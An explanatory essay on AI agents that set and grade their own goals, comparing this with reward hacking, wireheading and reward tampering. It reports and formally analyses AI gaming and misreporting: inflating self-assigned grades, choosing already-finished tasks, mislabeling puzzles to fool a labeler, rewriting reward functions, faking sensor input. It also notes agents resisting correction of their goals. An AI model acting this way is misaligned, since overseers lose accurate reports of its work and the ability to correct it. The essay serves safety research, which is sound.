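# Agents that set and grade their own goals: why this invites gaming, and how it compares with reward tampering

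## Goals, rewards and checks in a learning agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot in a kitchen, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that edits files on a computer. Most agents work on tasks that people give them, and someone or something outside the agent decides whether the work succeeded. Some agents also choose their own tasks, and some of those judge their own success. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) want machines to build up skills as people do, by inventing problems for themselves and using internal feedback to tell when they have solved them. But a learning agent gets better at whatever earns it a good score, so if it has a say in both the task and the score, it may be able to raise the score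 without getting better at anything else.

### How reward shapes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually as probabilities (in this state, turn left seven times in ten). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning systems that surprised their builders, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. Actions that bring the mug closer to the sink earn positive reward, and breaking it earns negative reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. Later rewards are often discounted, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

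REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, uses rewards to make actions more frequent. The training program keeps a running average of recent rewards and subtracts it from each new one. If the difference is positive, the program adjusts the policy to make the action just taken more probable; if it is negative, the program makes that action less probable. Suppose the robot puts the mug in the sink on one try in ten, earning 1 for that and 0 for anything else, so the running average is near 0.1. A success is then 0.9 above the average and a failure 0.1 below it. Each success therefore strongly raises the probability of putting the mug in the sink, while each failure slightly lowers the probability of whatever the robot did instead. After enough tries, the robot nearly always puts the mug in the sink.

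This calculation uses only the action and the number, so if a faulty camera sent a 1 whenever the robot faced the wall, the robot would learn to face the wall.

A language model can act as the agent in the loop. It can also be part of the environment and supply the reward, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Colas and colleagues note, however, that in the traditional arrangement the agent receives a reward for each step it takes but has no access to the function that computes it.

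### Who supplies the goal

A reward function usually describes one task. To train one agent on many tasks, researchers use a goal-conditioned reward function, which takes the goal as a second input. It is written R(s, g) and gives the reward for being in state s when the goal is g. If a mug is in the sink, the reward is 1 when g is "mug in the sink" and 0 when g is "mug on the shelf". In a maze, g might be a pair of coordinates, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent comes within some small distance of them.

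Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Under this definition, whoever invents a goal from scratch must also invent the function that measures progress.

In an ordinary system, engineers fix the set of goals in advance and write the reward function for each. Language-model agents are usually set up the same way, with the goal g and the reward function R both coming from outside the agent. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), for example, the agent starts from a goal in plain language, acts over a series of steps, and receives a reward of 1 if the whole series completes the task and 0 otherwise.

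An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", supplies its own goal, g. It observes its starting situation, draws a goal, acts towards it, computes its own reward with R(s, g), and updates its policy. More advanced versions also revise the reward function and the rule for drawing goals, which can favour easy, hard or novel ones. Colas and colleagues call any system that selects its own goals autotelic, though in the simplest ones the designer still writes R. They also show that whether a system is autotelic depends partly on what one counts as part of the agent. For example, the reinforcement-learning algorithm Agent57 starts each training episode by picking a setting that balances two kinds of reward. Its creators never mention goals, but it is autotelic if the mechanism that picks the setting counts as part of the agent.

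Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, built an autotelic agent for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. Its goals are phrases such as "a substance called sodium chloride". At the start of each episode the agent picks a phrase from those it has encountered so far, and it receives a reward of 1 when that phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. This crude rule can still require different kinds of action. If the phrase names an object in a closed cupboard, the agent has to open the cupboard, and if it names something that does not exist yet, such as steam, the agent has to make it. But "the agent" is also a valid goal, and because every room description lists the agent, that goal is met before the agent has done anything.

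### Four jobs in grading a task

Any graded task involves four jobs: choosing the task, setting the criterion (the rule for what counts as success), gathering evidence of what happened, and giving the verdict on whether a particular attempt meets the criterion.

In the usual arrangement, a maintainer might ask a coding agent to stop an online shop's search page from listing the same product twice. The maintainer keeps forty saved searches with their correct results, and the agent's change must get all forty right. A test server that the agent cannot alter runs the searches, and the maintainer reads the output and accepts the change or sends it back. The agent does not set the goal, choose the criterion, run the test or judge the result.

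Now suppose the maintainer writes only "improve this program". The agent reads the code and chooses its own task, which is to improve the function that handles dates. It also sets the criterion for success by writing five tests for that function. It then runs the tests, copies the output into a summary, and reports that the improvement is complete. The work may be excellent, but the maintainer learns from the summary only that the change passed tests the agent wrote.

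Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built something close to this in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, run code and read and write files, and told it to propose its own task whenever the user gave none. Left alone over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. The researchers judged that it solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly, falling back on exercises common in its training data and sometimes repeating a task because it had not recorded completing it.

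Their model received no further training, so its choices brought no reward. The same is true of the shop's coding agent as long as only the maintainer receives its reports. The reports become a reward once a developer uses them in training, for instance by reinforcing every session that ends in "complete".

Real systems divide the four jobs in different ways. The ScienceWorld agent chooses the task and computes the verdict, but the researchers set the criterion (a word-for-word match) and the simulator writes the text that serves as evidence. Even when a separate model gives the verdict, the model being judged may still control the evidence. Dharna and colleagues describe this happening in ACES, a system that invents programming puzzles to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. One language model writes each puzzle, and another labels the skills it requires. In a run that started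 from only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments at the top of its code that falsely described the puzzle as needing a skill such as tree traversal, when the code was a simple unrelated script. The labeler copied these claims, and the archive filled with mislabeled puzzles. The researchers repaired the system by showing the labeler the code without the comments.

### Reward hacking and its varieties

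The intended reward is the reward the designer would give on seeing what the agent achieved. The implemented reward is the number the system actually delivers. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, write the first as R\*(s), a function of the true state of the world, and the second as R̃(o), a function of an observation. For a cleaning robot, s includes the dirt on the floor and o is the picture from its camera. Other authors call the same pair true and proxy reward, or intended and observed reward. The distinction still applies when nobody assigned the goal, because the maintainer who wrote "improve this program" would value some changes and not others.

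Reward hacking means getting a high implemented reward without achieving what the designer intended, by any route. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact test for when two reward functions leave room for it. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite orders:

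J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the implemented reward counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. The owner ranks these outcomes the other way, valuing the first at 1 and the second at 2, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the implemented reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs. An incomplete criterion can therefore be harmless, but a small change in the owner's values can be enough to create a conflict. If the robot earns 1 for every room and the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 2, the two rankings never conflict. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, they do, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom together (2 against 1), while the owner would rather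 have the kitchen cleaned (3 against 2.5).

Specification gaming is reward hacking that exploits a badly written criterion without altering the reward process. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which researchers rewarded an agent with the game's own score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. Without changing how the game was scored, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, on fire and often in the wrong direction. In Dharna and colleagues' retelling, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

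In reward tampering, the agent improperly influences the reward process: its code, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could use it to set the score directly. Tampering has also occurred in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which language models, after training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in under one percent of cases, and the review calls the training conditions artificial.

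Researchers do not agree on the meanings of "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". Dharna and colleagues treat them as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for something a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for something it does in use.

### Wireheading, and where it ends

The word "wireheading" goes back to Olds and Milner's 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that their work began when Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received electrical stimulation through an electrode in its brain. The experimenters built a device that let the rat trigger the current itself. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will choose such stimulation over food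 and water.

A machine is wireheading when it controls its own reward signal instead of the outcomes the signal was meant to track. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) imagine a cleaning agent that finds where its reward is stored in memory and overwrites it with the highest possible value. This is a clear case of wireheading, but authors disagree about how much else the term should cover.

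A cleaning robot might feed its reward function a false picture of a spotless floor. Majha and colleagues call this wireheading, and they also use the term for tampering with the reward function or with the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues use it for interference with the reward program or its output and treat false inputs as a separate kind of tampering. The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits the term further to direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, which excludes even rewriting the reward function. A commenter on the post argues that all of these belong together because they have the same remedy, which is to have the agent judge its plans by how much trash they would really remove. Such an agent would have no reason to tamper in any of these ways.

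Another post, *Defining AI wireheading*, explores where wireheading begins, using the example of a machine whose reward depends on barometers. The post classes building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air as clearly wireheading. It calls the case of filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide "not so clear at all", since this really does raise the pressure.

It is similarly unclear how to classify a well-known experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot claw and judged whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Dharna and colleagues classify this under flawed reward and score functions, and Africa and Ting cite it as ordinary reward hacking, distinct from wireheading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, puts "camera-angle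 hacks" in the same category as reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering if the effects of tampering showed up in the state. Failing to penalise tampering would then be another flaw in the criterion.

Africa and Ting apply the term "wireheading" to a language model that writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward. The model's designers assigned it the grading, so it determines its own reward without breaking into anything or deceiving a sensor.

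## Why choosing the task and judging its success gives control of the reward

An agent that grades its own work can get full reward by giving itself full marks. If an agent chooses its own task, it can choose one that needs no work and get full reward while reporting the result truthfully. Each argument rests on assumptions that a real system may not satisfy.

### Full marks for any answer

Africa and Ting model a self-grading language model as a decision problem. Given a prompt, the agent produces an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1, and its implemented reward is g regardless of y's quality. For example, an agent asked for a one-sentence summary of a news article might write a poor summary, grade it 0.3 and receive a reward of 0.3. It could also grade the same summary 1 and receive a reward of 1.

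Their proof that the higher grade always pays covers a more general case, in which an agent acts repeatedly and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on an observation. Some actions change the observation only by changing the world, as when a robot washes a floor and the camera picture improves. These are task actions. Another action, a_w (the w stands for wireheading), changes the observation directly. Holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera would do this, and in the self-grading problem so does writing g = 1. The proof needs three assumptions:

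1. The action a_w always brings an expected reward of 1, the maximum.
2. No task action brings an expected reward above some bound r_task, which is less than 1.
3. The agent can take a_w in every state.

With discount factor γ, an agent that takes a_w at every step collects a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can collect more, because no single reward exceeds 1.

Now suppose the agent takes a task action once and afterwards acts as profitably as it can. It receives at most r_task for the first step. From the second step on it can collect at most 1/(1 − γ), discounted once, so its total is at most

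r_task + γ/(1 − γ).

The action a_w earns the best possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ). A task action earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). So a_w beats every task action by at least 1 − r_task, in every state and for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, full marks earn 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always claiming full marks is then worth 10 in total discounted reward. Acting honestly once and claiming full marks from then on is worth at most 9.2, and always acting honestly is worth 2. When each prompt stands alone, as in much language-model training, γ is 0, and the proof only needs to compare the immediate reward of 1 for claiming full marks with the average of 0.2 for an honest attempt.

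This calculation includes neither the intended reward nor the answer y. Any answer with a grade of 1 is optimal, whether it is excellent or nonsense. The lemma therefore implies that working gets the agent no extra reward, but not that the agent will stop working. If effort reduces the reward at all, for example through a small penalty for long answers, doing no work becomes optimal.

The second assumption fails on a task that the agent always performs perfectly, because an honest grade is then already 1. The third fails if inflating a grade can reduce the agent's future opportunities. Suppose the developer permanently shuts the agent down after its first inflated grade. With the numbers above, inflating the grade is worth 1 in total and honest work is worth 2, so the agent does better to work honestly. This result depends on later rewards counting for a lot. If γ were 0.5, honest work would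 be worth only 0.4, and the agent would do better to inflate the grade and be shut down.

### A goal that is already met

The second argument applies even when the agent grades its success accurately. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a typical set-up for an autotelic agent, in which the environment gives no reward. All reward comes from a goal-conditioned function r(s, g), where s is the state and g is a goal the agent has set itself. The agent can therefore raise its reward by choosing a goal that the current state already satisfies, whereas if someone else set g, it could do so only by changing s.

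Suppose the highest reward is 1 and the available goals include some g₀ that the present state already satisfies. Then

max over g of r(s, g) = r(s, g₀) = 1,

and no change to the world can improve on it. For the ScienceWorld agent, "the agent" was such a goal. A coding agent told to improve a program could choose the goal "the date function handles leap years" when the function already handles them. An outside examiner who ran the code would confirm that the goal was met.

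Colas and colleagues define each goal as having its own reward function, so an agent that chooses its goal also chooses the function that scores it. If the agent can also write new goals, it can add one that every state satisfies.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a result of nearly the same form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will hold next, where a utility function is a rule that scores any history of events from 0 to 1. A "hedonistic" agent, in their terms, scores each future moment by the function it will hold then. Its best policy is to adopt a function that returns 1 for every history, which gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the same sum as in Africa and Ting's proof. They illustrate this with a chess program that discovers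 a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to a constant 1, after which winning makes no difference to its score. An agent that can freely choose its goals would not need a bug, because its designers gave it the equivalent of that command.

Accepting only goals that are unmet at the start rules out g₀. Colas and colleagues mention one way to express such goals, by adding to the state a record of how it differs from the initial state. But the agent still gets the most reward by choosing whichever remaining goal it is surest to reach, such as renaming a variable. If the state of the environment carries over between rounds, a household robot could also leave a mug on the table at the end of each round and put it away at the start of the next.

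The timing of the goal choice also matters, because an agent that can name its goal after acting can count any outcome as a success. Hindsight learning is a legitimate use of this idea in reinforcement learning. The training program takes a failed attempt at one goal, finds a goal that the same events would have achieved, and trains the policy on that pairing. For example, if a robot tried to put a mug on the shelf but dropped it in the sink, the attempt can be used to teach it how to get a mug into the sink. According to Colas and colleagues, this greatly increases how much an agent learns from each attempt. It teaches the policy which actions lead to which outcomes, without rewarding the agent for choosing an easy goal. But if a developer counted the relabelled attempts as achievements, the agent would never be recorded as failing.

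Taking the choice of goal away from the agent may not be enough if the agent can influence whoever makes the choice. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent advises. Success is easier for a banker, so banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, even if both parents answer sincerely. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's behaviour can shift the reward function it should expect to end up with.

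Riggable processes can produce odd behaviour. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent in a small simulated grid where both parents would say "doctor". The agent learned to ask neither, so its reward function stayed at an even mixture of the two careers, and it went straight to the banker's money for a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the reward function the parents would have given it, the agent scored −0.1, and it could have scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

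The proposed remedy is to make the goal depend on facts that the agent cannot affect. For example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. An agent has much the same influence over its goal when a maintainer assigns whatever task the agent's report recommends.

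### Who picks the task and who gives the verdict

A small example puts the two powers side by side. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each pass, and a maintainer has three tasks in mind:

- Task A succeeds on 20 percent of honest attempts, and a success is worth 10 to the maintainer.
- Task B succeeds on 90 percent of honest attempts, and a success is worth 1.
- Task C needs no work, because somebody finished it last week. It passes every time and is worth 0.

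The table gives the average reward and value per round when the agent does whatever earns it the most.

| | Outside verdict | Agent's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintainer assigns A** | Reward 0.2, value 2 | Reward 1; value 2 if the agent does the work, 0 if it does not |
| **Agent chooses the task** | Agent selects C: reward 1, value 0 | Reward 1 on any task; value anywhere from 0 to 2 |

When the maintainer assigns task A and an outsider judges the result, the agent can raise its reward only by getting better at A. If the agent judges its own result on A, it earns a reward of 1 every round by reporting a pass, and the maintainer cannot tell from the reward whether the agent did any work.

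If the agent chooses its task freely and an outside judge grades the result, every verdict is correct, but the maintainer gets nothing. Over a hundred rounds, the agent collects a hundred passes on C. Had it worked on A, it would have collected about twenty passes and produced about 200 units of value. Removing C helps only a little, because the agent then moves to B, where it earns 0.9 reward and produces 0.9 units of value per round. Ranked by reward, the tasks are C, B, A, the reverse of their order by value. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this pair of reward functions is hackable, even though nobody has misreported anything.

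The reward is 1 in three of the four cells. If a developer notices false reports from an agent that holds both powers and brings in an outside judge, the agent can switch to C and still earn 1. If the developer instead assigns A but leaves the verdict with the agent, the agent can report a pass and still earn 1. Its reward depends on useful work only after the developer has removed both powers.

Adding the outside judge can even make things worse. When the agent grades itself, all three tasks earn the same reward, so it might happen to work honestly on A and produce 2 per round. With the outside judge, A earns 0.2 and C earns 1, so the agent now has a reason to abandon A.

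In the table, the criterion is part of the task. If the maintainer assigns A but lets the agent write the tests for it, the agent can write tests that the existing program already passes. It has then in effect chosen C, although the task is still called A. The agent doesn't alter the program that computes its reward in any of these cases. Everitt and colleagues analyse that kind of interference in their work on reward tampering.

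### Easy tasks make false verdicts unnecessary

In this example, the reward for honest work on a task, r_task, equals the chance of success, so it is 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. The gain from reporting a pass every time is 1 − r_task, which is 0.8 on A, 0.1 on B and 0 on C. An agent that has settled on C therefore gains nothing from a false verdict, and the lemma's second assumption no longer holds there.

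Likewise, an agent that always reports a pass earns 1 on A and gains nothing by moving to C. Either power alone raises the agent's reward from 0.2 to 1, and adding the other raises it no further, so the two are substitutes.

Grade inflation is the gap between the grade an agent gives itself and its measured success. On C, both are 1, so the gap is zero. An auditor who checked only whether the agent's verdicts were accurate would find no errors on C, even though the maintainer gets nothing from it.

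An agent that controls both the task and the verdict can also avoid a penalty on one by exploiting the other. Suppose spot checks catch enough false reports that each one reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 on average. An agent that attempts A and reports a pass every time now earns 1 − (0.8 × 0.1), or 0.92. Task C still earns 1, so even a small penalty on false reports is enough to make an agent that can choose any task choose C. If the developer instead subtracted 0.1 for choosing C and did not check the verdicts, C would earn 0.9, and the agent would do better to choose another task and report a pass on it.

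Choosing an easy task and falsely reporting a pass are substitutes only because every pass earns the same reward. Suppose the developer instead rewards each pass according to the task's value, with 10 for A, 1 for B and nothing for C. If someone else judges success, honest work earns an average of 2 on A, 0.9 on B and 0 on C, so the agent chooses A, which solves the problem of task choice. But if the agent judges its own success, it can earn 10 by reporting a pass on A every time, so the gain from false reports on A grows from 0.8 to 8. The scheme also needs someone other than the agent to set the tasks' values, because the agent could inflate those too.

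### Agents the argument does not cover

The argument applies only if the model gains something from its verdict. In one of their training conditions, Africa and Ting had the model grade itself but based the reward on an outside measure of the answer. No grade could then affect the reward, so the lemma's first assumption failed. The reward still gave the model no reason to grade itself accurately, because a grade of 0.2 and a grade of 1 led to the same reward. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate a grade that has no effect on training, because people could use it in deciding whether to deploy the model. The model can therefore gain from its verdict if anyone acts on it, even when the verdict doesn't affect the reward.

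Task choice has a similar condition: the reward for passing must also shape which goals the agent picks. In many of the autotelic systems that Colas and colleagues survey, it does not. The policy learns to maximise R(s, g) for whatever goal comes up, while a separate rule draws the goals. It may favour goals of middling difficulty, or goals on which the agent's performance is changing. One such rule scores each group of goals by

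(1 − SR) × LP,

where SR is the agent's success rate and LP, for learning progress, is how much its performance has recently changed. Task C has a success rate of 1, so it scores 0. If success on A and on B had each recently risen by 0.1, A would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B would score 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the rule would favour A. The argument about goals that are already met therefore does not apply to a system like this one. The success rates do come from verdicts, though, and if the agent gives those falsely, it will distort the choice of goals as well.

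An agent that cares about the outcome itself is a different kind of exception. Everitt, Filan and colleagues contrast their hedonistic agent with a realistic one, which judges every future by its current utility function and takes into account that its future self will act on the new one. A realistic chess program would leave the bug alone. It still values wins, and a future self with a constant utility would win fewer games because it would have no reason to play well. They prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy will make only changes that leave its later actions just as good by its original standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier concluded that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will not choose to change its utility function. A realistic agent that shared the maintainer's values would score A at 2, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and would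 work on A even if it held both powers.

But under these results the agent keeps whatever goal it already has. If that goal is to collect passes, C serves it perfectly, and the agent can choose C without changing its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note a similar gap in the chess example, since their theorem does not rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to receive rewards for games it has not won. They also point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original goal. An autotelic agent may also start without any particular goal. Someone would then have to tell it which outcomes to care about, which is part of the work its designers hoped to hand over.

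Finally, both arguments identify the policy that earns the most reward, but a trained agent may not end up with that policy. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people often confuse the two. He argues that reward strengthens the ways of thinking and acting that led to it. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a can learns to recognise trash, pick it up and drop it in the can, none of which requires it to think about reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best policy, but Turner argues that their conditions do not hold for agents in the real world, which cannot safely try every action. An agent that has never pressed its own reward button has had no button-pressing reinforced, just as people do not inevitably become cocaine addicts because cocaine would be rewarding. Turner limits the essay to methods such as REINFORCE and does not analyse how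 pretraining a language model affects the argument. A forum post titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Self-grading is a harder case for Turner's argument than the reward button, because the agent already writes a grade on every attempt and has nothing to discover. If the grades vary by chance, REINFORCE makes those above the running average more probable and those below it less probable. The grades can therefore drift upwards without any plan to obtain reward, through the same blind strengthening that Turner describes. Task choice can drift in the same way if the reward for passing also trains the choice, but the agent has to pick something like C at least once before training can reinforce it. How far either drift goes depends on the strength and length of the training.

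Some models appear to take account of what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents about its grader. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour measured how strongly the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's. In successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, this difference grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the difference in comparisons that left out the grader stayed close to zero.

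Højmark and colleagues distinguish this tendency from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without reasoning about how it earns reward, and a model that does reason about its grader may still behave well. Either such a habit or reasoning about the grader could lead a model to inflate its own grades. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, and knows that its own grade is the reward, would not have to discover high grades by chance.

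## How self-graded goals differ from reward tampering

An agent that sets its own goal or grades its own work raises its reward by using powers its designers gave it. An agent that tampers with its reward process interferes with something they meant it to leave alone. Everitt and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) examine in detail when a reward-maximising agent has a reason to tamper, and how to design agents that have none. Their remedies protect a self-graded agent only in some circumstances.

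### Changing the rule that computes reward

In their account, the reward process includes sensors that supply information about the world, a program that turns that information into a number, and often a way for the user to update the program. Reward-function tampering means improperly influencing the program or its updates. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write one itself, and replaces its reward function with a version that always returns the maximum.

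Everitt and colleagues use "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function) to define which influence is improper. Under these conditions, the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, either from the start or eventually. Typically, the agent must leave the source code alone and must not corrupt the feedback that trains the reward function. The user may have stated these conditions or merely assumed them. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

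Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the system starts with a faulty setting that rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes through the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares control the numbers directly, and standing on one of them flips its sign. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the squares that control the θs.

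An agent that maximises its total reward breaks these conditions. It sets both numbers to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. One rock and one diamond in the goal area now earn 2 per step. The intended function would give 0 for the pair and 1 for the diamond alone.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the example with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The user hopes that the agent will earn reward along the path

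action → state of the world → reward.

But the diagram also contains the path

action → reward parameters → reward,

where the parameters are the two θs. The agent can raise its reward along this path without moving a single diamond. An arrow means only that one thing may influence another, so a diagram with no such path rules out a reason to tamper, while a diagram with one does not prove that a reason exists.

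Whether the agent has tampered also depends on what the designer intended. A list of the grid's squares, moves and rewards does not show that two of the squares count as the reward function, or that the agent should stay off them. Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody could identify tampering from such a list alone.

### Changing what the rule receives

An agent can also leave the reward function intact and feed it false information, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering. They imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

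Some changes in the information an agent receives are harmless. For example, a robot's camera shows something different whenever the robot turns its head. Tampering begins when the agent pushes the relationship between its observations and the facts that matter for the task outside the intended range. If a cleaning robot puts a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the camera still works, but the image no longer depends on whether the floor is dirty.

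In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. The agent's actions now affect the reward by changing what it observes.

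Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had already studied an extreme version of this problem. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each time the agent acts, it chooses both an ordinary action in the world and a program that the box uses to rewrite its observations. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box.

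The reinforcement-learning agent would set its reward permanently to 1, once it was confident enough that the box existed. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of r̄, it starts using the box at the latest when it gives the box's existence a probability above

1/(2 − r̄).

This limit is about 0.56 when the honest average is 0.2 and about 0.91 when the average is 0.9. An agent that already does well has less to gain, so it may need stronger evidence.

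A second agent, whose fixed goal is defined in terms of what it observes, uses the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that seeks correct predictions feeds itself observations that are easy to predict. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to avoid the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the outside world.

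The goal-seeking agent keeps its goal fixed and gets full marks by faking evidence that it met the goal. An agent that sets itself an easy goal changes the goal instead, without faking the evidence.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that fakes evidence by corrupting its observations may also lose information it needs, if its reward function uses the same observations. The agent avoids this loss if it and its reward function have separate sensors. A language model that grades itself avoids it too, because it can write a 1 beside a poor answer without losing any information about the answer.

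### Where self-grading resembles tampering

An agent that chooses its own goal can raise its reward through that choice, so there is a path

action → goal → reward

beside the intended one. The goal plays the same part here as the θs in the grid. If the agent also gives the verdict, there is a path from its action through the verdict to the reward. In each case the agent can earn more without producing the outcome that the designer wanted.

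Suppose the designer of the grid had invited the agent to use the two θ squares to choose its own settings. The agent could make the same moves, earn the same reward and leave the same useless pile of rocks and diamonds, but it would no longer be tampering, because visiting those squares would no longer breach a condition. A monitor for forbidden moves would find none, so someone would have to judge whether the settings the agent chose were any good.

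A designer's implicit assumption that an agent will not exploit mistakes should not count as an intended-RF condition. Designers always assume this, so if it counted, almost all reward hacking would be tampering. For example, a maintainer who lets a coding agent choose its own tasks presumably assumes that it will choose useful ones. An agent that chose a finished task would breach that assumption, but the breach alone would not be tampering. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude the gaming of a badly written reward function from tampering. Their typical conditions concern how the agent treats the code and the feedback, which a monitor can often check without judging the value of the work.

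An easy goal also leaves the measurement accurate. An outside check on the leap-year goal would confirm the agent's report, whereas someone who looked at the goal area in the second grid would not find the fake diamonds there.

A false verdict is closer to tampering. A developer who asks a model to grade its answers expects the grades to depend on their quality, just as the number of diamonds in the robot's view should depend on the number in the goal area. A model that gives every answer a 1 breaks this relationship, which fits the definition of input tampering even though the developer asked for the grade. Africa and Ting also treat false grades as input tampering in the formal model they use to prove that an agent always benefits from giving itself full marks.

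A false grade is still harder to identify as deliberate than a fake diamond. An honest robot has no reason to tape a picture of a diamond to a camera lens, but an honest self-grading model has to write a grade every time, and a grade of 0.8 for work that deserves 0.7 may simply be a mistake. To tell mistakes from gaming, a developer would have to compare many grades with an independent measure.

| | What the agent changes | Does the evidence still match the world? | Does the agent touch anything off limits? |
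|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward-function tampering** | The rule that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it | Yes | Usually |
| **Input tampering** | The information that the rule receives | No | Usually |
| **Easy self-set goal, graded accurately** | The goal | Yes | No |
| **False verdict on its own work** | The verdict | No | No |

Africa and Ting argue that the remedy for gaming is a better-written reward function, while the remedy for tampering is a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. An easy self-set goal does not fit neatly into either category. The agent's success is measured accurately, as in ordinary gaming, but correcting one badly chosen goal achieves little if the agent can choose another just as easy. The developer therefore has to limit the agent's control over the goal, which is closer to the remedy for tampering.

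### When tampering has nothing to add

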